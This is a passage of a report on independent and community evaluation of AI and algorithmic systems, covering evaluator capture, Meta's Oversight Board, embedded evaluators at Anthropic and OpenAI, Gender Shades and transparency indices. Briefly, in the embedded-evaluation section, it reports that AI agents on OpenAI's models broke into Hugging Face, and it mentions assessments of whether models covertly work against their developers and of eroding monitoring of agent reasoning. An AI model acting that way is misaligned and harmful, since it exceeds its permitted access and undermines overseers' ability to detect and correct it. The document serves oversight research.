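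The EPA's final plan covered 23 states. ELR's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) explains that the EPA assumed all 23 would take part when it worked out which pollution controls would improve the air downwind most cost-effectively. Critics had objected during the comment period that the calculation might not hold if some states dropped out. The EPA added a provision that the plan would still apply unchanged to the remaining states if that happened. Lower courts later suspended the EPA's rejection of several states' own plans, which took those states out of the federal plan.

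Three states and several industry groups asked the Supreme Court to suspend the plan while their lawsuit continued, and in June 2024 the Court agreed by five votes to four. The majority accepted that there might be a good reason why the number of states made no difference, but wrote that "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA’s “Good Neighbor” Emissions-Regulation Plan*, 2024).

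The Court found only that the challengers were likely to win. It did not finally decide the case, or find that the plan was bad for the air or too expensive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, disagreeing that the challengers were likely to win. The Driller's *Supreme Court Halts Enforcement of EPA’s Good Neighbor Plan* reports that she wrote that evidence in the record contradicted the claim that the EPA had not explained itself well enough.

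This gives agencies a much stronger incentive than X had. Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* warns that an inadequate response to such comments can undo a whole rule. If a similar law covered the housing-benefit chatbot, a resident could ask a judge to suspend its launch because the city had never answered the point about appeals. The city could launch it once it had given an adequate reason. Such a duty is good at stopping careless refusals, but a determined sponsor can still refuse if it can defend its decision.

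The duty to give reasons also helps any group able to use it. In *Ohio*, states and industry groups used it to halt a plan meant to protect people downwind from other states' pollution. In *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch*, a 2006 study of 40 federal rules, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee found that interest groups' comments often change the final text. *A Bias Towards Business?*, which she published the same year with Jason Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the rules, and their influence grew with businesses' share of the comments. This result contradicted earlier research, so the question remains open.

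Residents who comment on a city's chatbot would face a similar imbalance, since the vendor can pay lawyers to write its objections. The city could fund an advice service to help residents write theirs.

### The Participation Ledger

Even a well-reasoned answer can become false when the vendor changes the model. In February 2026, Mushkani, the researcher behind the *Voices in the Loop* catalogue, proposed a more detailed register to deal with this. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) calls it a Participation Ledger. An outsider should be able to use this machine-readable database to trace a workshop comment to a change in an AI system, and then to a test of whether the change worked.

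The design begins with an evidence standard, which lists what the organisers must record about each contribution. It covers the contributor's role, how the organisers recruited people, what they paid, and what the contributor agreed to. For example, a resident might let developers use her question for testing but not for training. Contributors can use pseudonyms and choose whether to give information about their identity.

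Engineers then link each change to the contributions that led to it and to at least one repeatable test. In Mushkani's example, workshop participants notice that a tool that draws proposed public spaces leaves continuous wheelchair paths out of its pictures of a waterfront promenade.

1. A facilitator records the prompt and the complaint.
2. The engineers change the tool's instructions and add a check on its pictures, and link both to the complaint.
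3. They store a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide written by the participants. The tool passes this test.
4. A later version of the tool fails the same test, and the failure goes into the ledger.
5. A community steward, for instance a local organisation that represents the participants, issues a "capability voucher". This pauses the picture-drawing function until the engineers have fixed it and it passes again.

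The participants who wrote the test can also earn credits when it catches a fault, which the sponsor may convert into payment.

With a voucher, residents could avoid having to persuade anyone that a returning fault matters, but only if the organisation using the tool has agreed to obey it. Otherwise, the voucher is a well-documented request that the organisation can refuse. A city could build the pause into its own software or write it into the vendor's contract. Mushkani's model clause makes it a breach of contract for a vendor to deliver a new version without an up-to-date ledger.

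The links in the ledger also depend on the engineers' honesty. They record which contributions the engineers say they acted on, and an engineer could leave out an inconvenient one. The software can detect later deletions and edits, but not entries that were never made. Mushkani proposes letting stewards co-sign changes, or block a release that lacks the required links and tests.

To see how much of this information projects already publish, Mushkani reviewed the documents of four participatory projects on urban planning and public space.

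| What the documents should explain | Fully explained | Partly explained | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How organisers recruited people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Who played which role | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| What people consented to | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| What people were paid | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Which contribution led to which change | 0 | 3 | 1 |

None of the four projects had published a full record of how contributions led to changes. They may have kept better records than they published, and four projects cannot represent the field. But Mushkani had co-written papers on three of them, so these were not careless organisations picked to make a point. If researchers who care about participation leave out these details, a vendor with no duty to publish them probably will too.

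Nobody has yet tested the ledger design in a working public service. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the data format and drew up questions for interviews with purchasing staff, community stewards and engineers. It is unknown whether a city would pay for the extra record-keeping or let a steward pause a tool the week before a public meeting.

Mushkani also warns that organisations may focus on filling in the fields instead of sharing power, and that a detailed trail can expose the people in it. Someone who reports that a chatbot mishandled her benefit claim may not want the benefits office to know who she is. Pseudonyms and restricted access would help her, but would also make it harder for outsiders to check that her complaint was answered.

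## Independent control of the evaluation process

A sponsor can answer every finding honestly and still avoid trouble by making sure that nobody finds anything serious. It can do this by choosing easy questions, but it usually has other ways too, because it also supplies the system and pays the testers.

### Where a sponsor can steer

An evaluator is "captured" when it serves the sponsor's interests instead of its own task. This can happen at any of eight points.

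| Point of influence | What independence requires | A sign of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Evaluators can add questions, including whether the system should exist | The most serious complaint is "out of scope" |
| Recruitment | Someone other than the sponsor picks participants, by a published method | People whom the system has harmed are missing |
| System version | Evaluators test the version that people will use and can confirm that it is the same | Users soon meet faults that the evaluators could not reproduce |
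| Access | Evaluators get logs, past complaints, staff and enough time | The sponsor chooses whom they may talk to, or data arrive on the last day |
| Analysis | Evaluators keep the raw results and write the summary | The summary is milder than the transcripts |
| Publication | Evaluators publish on a date fixed beforehand and can say what the sponsor removed | The redactions all concern bad news |
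| Funding | The money does not depend on the findings, a renewal or other business | The evaluator is also selling something to the sponsor |
| Appointment and dismissal | Outsiders appoint evaluators for fixed terms and remove them only for stated causes | Critical members lose their seats |

None of these signs proves capture. A report may be late because the evaluators were slow, and a city has good reason to keep claimants' names out of one. But a sponsor that shows several of these signs owes people an explanation.

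Independent control at seven points in an evaluation may achieve little if the eighth is not independent. Suppose a university recruits and pays the disabled residents who test the housing-benefit chatbot, and publishes whatever they find. If the vendor gives them a version with an instruction about appeals that the public version lacks, they will honestly report that its advice is correct, even though the public may get different advice.

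Independent recruitment can also miss the right people. The chatbot's advice goes wrong when a claim has been refused. If only one disabled resident in twenty has had a claim refused, and the university picks twelve disabled residents at random, there is a 54% chance that it picks nobody with a refused claim. The university should look for these people, but only the city may know who they are. The city could post the invitations and let people reply directly to the university, so that the city never learns who took part.

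### Published advice to an English police force

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had an ethics committee to advise on its data tools since 2019. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee advises the chief constable and the elected commissioner who oversees the force. Its members come from universities, industry, charities, public bodies and policing, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of the committee's influence. Like Oakland's privacy commission, it cannot stop a project, but the commissioner's office publishes its papers and minutes.

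| Tool | What members questioned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of modern slavery (2020) | Police lawyers had written the legal advice, and a member wanted an outside opinion | The reply was no: there was no known precedent and no clear benefit |
| Chatbot for 101, the non-emergency number | Callers might take it for a person, speak another language or need an ambulance | The force told callers that it was a machine and let them bypass it to reach a person |
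| Video Analytics, which searches footage for objects | It could lead to mass surveillance, so members wanted it used only for serious crimes | The concerns contributed to the policy for using it |
| Algorithm that predicts serious harm in stalking cases | It might make many wrong predictions and amount to predictive policing | The committee asked to see it again after further development |

The exchange about modern slavery is in papers published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020). The committee, now called the West Midlands Police Ethics Panel, reports the other three cases in its *Annual Report 2024/25*.

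The chatbot changes are the best evidence of influence because anyone can check them by calling 101. The claim about video is much weaker, since the panel did not report whether the force had accepted the limit to serious crimes. The panel was also describing its own success to the commissioner's governance board. The chief executive of the commissioner's office became a member in the same year that the panel claimed to have strengthened its independence. The study of its influence drew on 26 interviews, but the committee's own chair, Oswald, presented the findings to a police readership in *Bridging the gap*.

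One benefit of publishing the panel's papers is that residents can find out which AI tools the police have, so they can object to them. When someone used freedom-of-information law to ask which AI projects the force had, West Midlands Police pointed to the panel's reports and minutes.

The panel is a group of experts and does not claim to speak for the people the police film or arrest. In its annual report, it recommended more ways for communities to take part in designing and evaluating the tools.

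### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has far more protection from its sponsor. Meta, then called Facebook, launched the board in 2019 and funds it through a trust. The company gave the trust $130 million that year and another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot take this money back. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees may remove them for breaking a code of conduct but not for how they decide a case.

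The Board chooses which appeals to hear from users who think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave it up. Its rulings on these posts are binding. It also makes non-binding recommendations, which Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes, and Meta must answer them publicly within 60 days.

Some of this advice has changed what users see. Meta began labelling AI-generated and altered content in 2024 after the Board recommended it, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta also made its notices more specific for posts it removes after a government complains that they broke local law. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), written for Meta, reported that the share of affected users who received such a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

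The overall success rate is harder to establish. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counted 317 recommendations since 2021 and grouped together the 74% that Meta had implemented, had in progress, or described as work it already did. The Board asks for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented. But work in progress may never be finished, and a recommendation that Meta was already following changed nothing. The 74% is therefore closer to an upper limit on uptake than to a measure of it. Some of the other 26% may have been awaiting an answer rather than refused.

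Two Board members gave newer figures in July 2026 in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026): the Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". If this is the same measure as the 74%, "adopted" overstates it.

Meta tracks its own progress on the Board's recommendations. Turner reported that the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal. In an appendix on the second half of that year, Meta listed the recommendations it was tracking by status, and the lists add up to 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 "long term" and 2 with "no further updates". These 89 are a selection, so they do not give a success rate for all 326, but they show that much of the work was unfinished.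 Outsiders also have to wait longer for updates, because Meta and the Board agreed to replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones (Meta, 2025).

### What critics object to

The most common objection to the Board is its narrow jurisdiction. It can order Meta to restore a post, but not to change the software that decides how many people see it. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board could only criticise the changes afterwards as hasty. Later that year, it agreed to advise Meta on introducing Community Notes outside the United States.

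Meta can reply that the Board's jurisdiction is growing, because the Board first took up the company's practice of disabling accounts in late 2025. The Board can also use a case about a single post to recommend changes to rules that cover billions of users, but those changes take effect only if Meta agrees.

Access has been a problem even with single posts. When the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven of them, including some about how its features had affected the visibility of his posts.

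Critics also point out that Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, who then selected the other founding members together with the company. This matters less as members are replaced, but funding may matter more over time. The trust protects what Meta has already paid in, but a board that expects to need another $150 million has a reason not to antagonise its only donor. The Board maintains that it is independent of Meta and its financial support. It has since made its co-chairs managers of the company that runs it, to bring strategy and budget together. This gives the people who judge Meta more control over their own budget, but it may also leave them responsible for securing the next payment.

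### Advice from two Board members to AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos urged developers of the most advanced AI to set up independent bodies that decide specific questions about whether a company is living up to its stated values. Such a body would have:

- funding that the company cannot withdraw
- members from around the world with fixed, staggered terms, removable only for cause
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act
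- published decisions with reasons
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both.

The body should also choose its own members and apply standards that the company cannot change for convenience, such as international human rights law.

They tested Anthropic against some of these conditions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the company's board, an arrangement they called genuinely innovative. But the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders can override the trust under powers few people understand. They also noted that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no enforcement mechanism.

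Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in the oversight model they recommend, and they concede that the Board is "far from perfect". Their conditions cover funding, appointment, dismissal and publication well, but omit access to evidence. A board can judge a post by reading it, but to judge whether an AI model follows its constitution, it needs tests, training data and records of past incidents that perhaps only the developer has.

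### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how these "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's, allowing them to watch models in training, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

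Independent control of the evaluation process would be a large improvement on normal practice. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

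Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a joint business group in December 2025. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to other companies, so a harsh report on Claude could cost it sales. When NPR asked about this conflict, Accenture referred to press releases that did not mention it.

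On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to meet at least three conditions, listed in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. No leading AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or governments in the long term.

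An evaluator that refuses the sponsor's money can still have other ties to it. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and employees. METR has disclosed that it gets free use of companies' models, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on its projects have close friends or relatives at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Disclosure is a reasonable way to handle friendships, but a sales partnership is easier to avoid, because Anthropic could have picked a firm that does not sell its products.

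### Who controls the report

Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But with new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

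Companies have legitimate secrets, but the details they most want to protect may be the ones that show whether a model is dangerous. An earlier investigation of OpenAI shows the difficulty. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the records. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

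OpenAI redacted the report and commented on a draft. METR and Redwood said that this removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after an accident, and that this influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report. A right to publish offers little protection against this, because the sponsor does not have to ask for a milder report when the evaluators already know it can decline to invite them again.

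### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said talking to METR was his job. He believed the real cause was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang warned that the remaining staff would now be afraid to speak. The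 three feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

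The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published what it says the researchers shared, and the researchers may not know everything its investigation found. Whoever is right, employees who have seen three colleagues leave after working with outsiders will hesitate to tell an evaluator which logs matter, and evaluators rely on that help. A company could limit the damage by telling its staff in writing what they may share and letting someone outside management review any dismissal connected with an evaluation.

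### The terms that OpenAI agreed

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their tasks and limits differ.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Staff may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
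| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors have less access than an employee, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

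Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four projects but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic had named such checks as one purpose of embedded evaluation.

Some of the terms are better than the criticism suggests, because they let outsiders see when the company influences the evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If an employee tells Apollo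 something it cannot independently establish, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, but may disclose that OpenAI refused to do so.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desks. It will list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights resemble a "comply or explain" rule, because OpenAI can still refuse access but risks having the refusal published.

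Little had been tested by December, since Transluce's six weeks were due to start early that month and Apollo's two reports depend on a four-month project. Transluce's report could not appear before 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety, which several companies signed in September. That accord is voluntary, and no US or EU law requires outside evaluation, so an assessor that OpenAI shuts out has no legal recourse. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Anthropic had promised in September to announce further evaluators within weeks, and that its deal with Accenture is not exclusive.

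### Experts and the people affected

All of these evaluators are experts. Neither company's pledge reserves a place for users or other people the models affect, and none of the four tasks at OpenAI includes asking them what to look for. These tasks require technical skill, since a benefit claimant is unlikely to spot deception in a training log, but an expert looking for deception is just as unlikely to notice that a chatbot sends people with refused claims to the wrong form.

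The two kinds of evaluation could be combined. The residents who test the housing-benefit chatbot could choose a technical expert to work inside the vendor on their behalf, on terms written into the city's contract. The residents would decide which faults to pursue, and the expert would check that the version they tested was the one in public use and find out why a fix had failed. The city would pay the expert's fee into a fund before the work began, and only the residents could dismiss the expert.

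## Repeating the evaluation after the system changes

Suppose the residents' technical expert confirms in April that the housing-benefit chatbot now tells people with refused claims to appeal. In October the vendor moves the chatbot to a newer model, so the expert's report no longer describes the system in use. The residents have to run their test again to find out whether the fix is still there.

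Repeating the test can also change how the sponsor acts from the start, because a city that needs the residents to return next year could lose credibility by ignoring them now.

### When future credit is enough

The earlier model of the sponsor's choice covered a single evaluation. Suppose the sponsor runs one every year, sees no value in the fix itself (*v* = 0), and faces no penalty from anyone. It gains *g* from each round as long as people give it credit for listening. If it ignores one finding, they permanently stop giving it that credit.

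A sponsor that always acts earns *g* − *hc* in an average year, which is its gain from the process minus the chance of needing a fix multiplied by the cost of the fix. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be how much a payoff next year is worth to the sponsor compared with the same payoff now. All future years together are then worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ), times the average year's earnings. The sponsor has already collected this year's *g*, so by ignoring a finding it saves *c* and gives up that future. It acts when

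*c* ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (*g* − *hc*).

With *g* = 4, *h* = 0.5 and *c* = 5, an average year is worth 1.5 to the sponsor. At δ = 0.8 the future is worth 6, so the sponsor pays 5 for the fix to protect that future value. At δ = 0.7 the future is worth only 3.5, so the sponsor ignores the finding. The sponsor needs a δ of at least about 0.77 to act. If *g* were 2, the sponsor would lose 0.5 in an average year and would not act however patient it was. Repetition therefore works only on sponsors that profit from being seen to listen.

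Future credit serves the same purpose as the penalty *L* did before, and it also depends on detection. If outsiders notice only three in ten ignored findings, the expected loss at δ = 0.8 falls from 6 to 1.8. They would have to notice at least five in six for the expected loss to reach 5.

### What shortens a sponsor's horizon

The value of δ also depends on how likely a next round is. A city that discounts next year by 5%, but sees one chance in five that the project will end before then, has a δ of 0.76, which is slightly too low. The project may end because the vendor's contract runs out or a new council cancels the chatbot. A product manager who expects to change jobs within a year has even less reason to care about the company's reputation three years from now.

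Long gaps between rounds have the same effect. If the sponsor with a δ of 0.8 runs its evaluation every two years and earns the same credit each time, δ per round falls to 0.64 and the future is worth less than 2.7.

Announcing a last round weakens the sponsor's reason to act on what people find. In a pilot with three rounds, the sponsor can ignore the third round's findings because it no longer needs residents' trust for a later round. Residents who expect this will not trust the sponsor in the third round whatever it does in the second, so it can ignore the second round's findings too, and the same reasoning applies to the first. It is better to set no end date and to start a new round when a certain event occurs, such as a change of the underlying model. The sponsor should not control whether a round starts, because it could then end the series as soon as a finding looks expensive to address.

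The model probably overstates the benefit of repeating the evaluation, because it assumes that one ignored finding permanently destroys the sponsor's credibility. Many of the Irish survey respondents forgot within a few questions what an assembly had recommended. Residents who depend on the chatbot may come back even after the city has ignored them, because they still need it to work. A sponsor can also start again with a new evaluator, as X did when it replaced its auditor.

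### Gender Shades and its re-audit

*Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The results don't describe what these companies sell today, but the case is still useful because researchers rarely get to measure the same products before and after a public finding.

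Researchers, not a community organisation, led Gender Shades. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the project began as Buolamwini's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, inspired by her own struggles with face-detection software. She was therefore one of the people affected, but nobody had elected or asked her to speak for the others.

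Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned faces, as many as 95% in one case. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from pictures of members of parliament, about 46% of whom had darker skin and 45% of whom were women. They classified skin with a scale dermatologists use. They counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, which revealed differences that an overall error rate would have mostly hidden.

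The researchers tested the software in May 2017. That December they sent the companies a version of the paper that didn't name them, and in February 2018 they published the names. Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way, warning the company privately and giving it some time to respond before they tell the public.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 with the same photographs, which the researchers had not shared with any company in the meantime. It also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which *Gender Shades* had named.

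| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months, and these made far fewer errors. Error rates for lighter-skinned men barely changed because they were already below 1%.

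IBM's result shows why someone other than the sponsor should repeat the test. In its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only guesses its software made with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every guess and found an error rate about five times as high. IBM had reduced the error rate by roughly half, although its own figure suggested it had nearly solved the problem.

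### Did publication cause the improvement?

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first study, so the two were not a random sample.

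Other evidence makes it likely that the audit had some effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains were for the group the study had singled out. Amazon's and Kairos's results make it unlikely that the whole industry had solved the problem by then for unrelated reasons. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from being named. Kairos knew about the study and still made many errors a few months later. This fits the idea that companies respond when a table compares them with their competitors, but Kairos is only one company.

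The improvement was also narrow. A company could have fixed everything *Gender Shades* measured and still sold software that led police to the wrong person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

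IBM tried to gather more varied faces by building a facial-recognition dataset from Flickr photographs, whose subjects had never agreed to this use. Evaluators who repeated only the original test would have counted the lower error rate as progress and missed this new problem.

After the protests for racial equality in June 2020, three of the audited companies went beyond fixing their software. IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. Campaigners had cited *Gender Shades* in their demands, but the protests make it impossible to tell how much the two audits contributed to these decisions.

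### Three rounds of a transparency score

A longer series of evaluations gives a less encouraging result. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by university researchers, scores the developers of large AI models out of 100 on how much they disclose, for example about their training data or how people use their products. Experts do the scoring, and a company can score well by disclosing everything about a harmful model. But the index has run three times, so it is a useful test of whether repeated public scoring leads to lasting gains.

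| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the other six |

The rise in 2024 was partly real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies published new information relevant to 16.6 of the 100 indicators on average. But the researchers had also started asking companies for reports, so some companies may have had the information ready in 2023 and not been asked.

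The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter, so that a developer could no longer earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". The researchers had good reasons to update the test, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said from the start that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. But because the test changed so much, the drop from 58 to 41 doesn't measure how much less companies disclose.

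Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Stricter indicators alone are unlikely to explain such different losses. Mistral's loss may partly reflect its decision not to submit a report, but Meta submitted one and still lost half its score. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025.

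The clearest reversal is at AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer whose score rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Anyone who compares only its 2023 and 2025 totals will miss this loss, so a community that repeats an evaluation should report separately on each earlier gain.

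Companies also dropped out easily, with fourteen submitting reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined in 2025, and one company said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues could still score six companies that had sent nothing, using what those companies had published. Residents could likewise evaluate a chatbot that anyone can use without its owner's cooperation, but not a program that ranks housing applications inside a city office.

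### Standing tools for community tests

Groups that test a system year after year need somewhere to record what they find. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a free browser extension for this purpose. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user fills in a short form with five fields: what happened, what she wanted, how it went, a link to the conversation, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The software stores her answers with the full transcript. Other communities can change the questions or adapt the tool to a different chatbot.

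In a two-week trial, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but 45 of the conversations had failed to do what the student wanted. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate, but still rated the conversation 4. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without, so a company that treats long conversations as a sign of enthusiasm may be misreading failed ones.

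These students chose which conversations to report, so the failure rate does not apply to all their ChatGPT use. It would also be a poor way to compare two versions of the chatbot. Coding conversations failed 32% of the time, compared with about 12% for requests for plans and advice. If the students started a programming course between rounds, the overall rate could rise even if the chatbot had not changed. To compare versions fairly, they would have to compare similar tasks or put their old opening questions to the new version. They could not replay a long conversation exactly, because each message depends on the answer before it.

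Weval, a platform from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, suits such before-and-after comparisons better. A group writes test questions and describes what a good answer should contain, and Weval scores the answers of different AI models. The group can then ask each new model the same questions. The Collective Intelligence Project has also worked on community evaluation in India, where an English-only test would miss many of the people who use these systems.

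No developer appears to have agreed in advance to act on results from MonitrLLM, Weval or the Indian work. Ojewale and colleagues describe no arrangement with OpenAI, whose product the students tested. They leave open who would own the data and what the institution running the tool would owe contributors. They also acknowledge that researchers designed the form, although a community evaluation should start from the community's own questions. For now, such tools can embarrass a developer, as *Gender Shades* did. A city could make a community's test binding by writing it into its contract with a chatbot vendor and requiring the chatbot to pass again after every update.

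### Keeping the test meaningful

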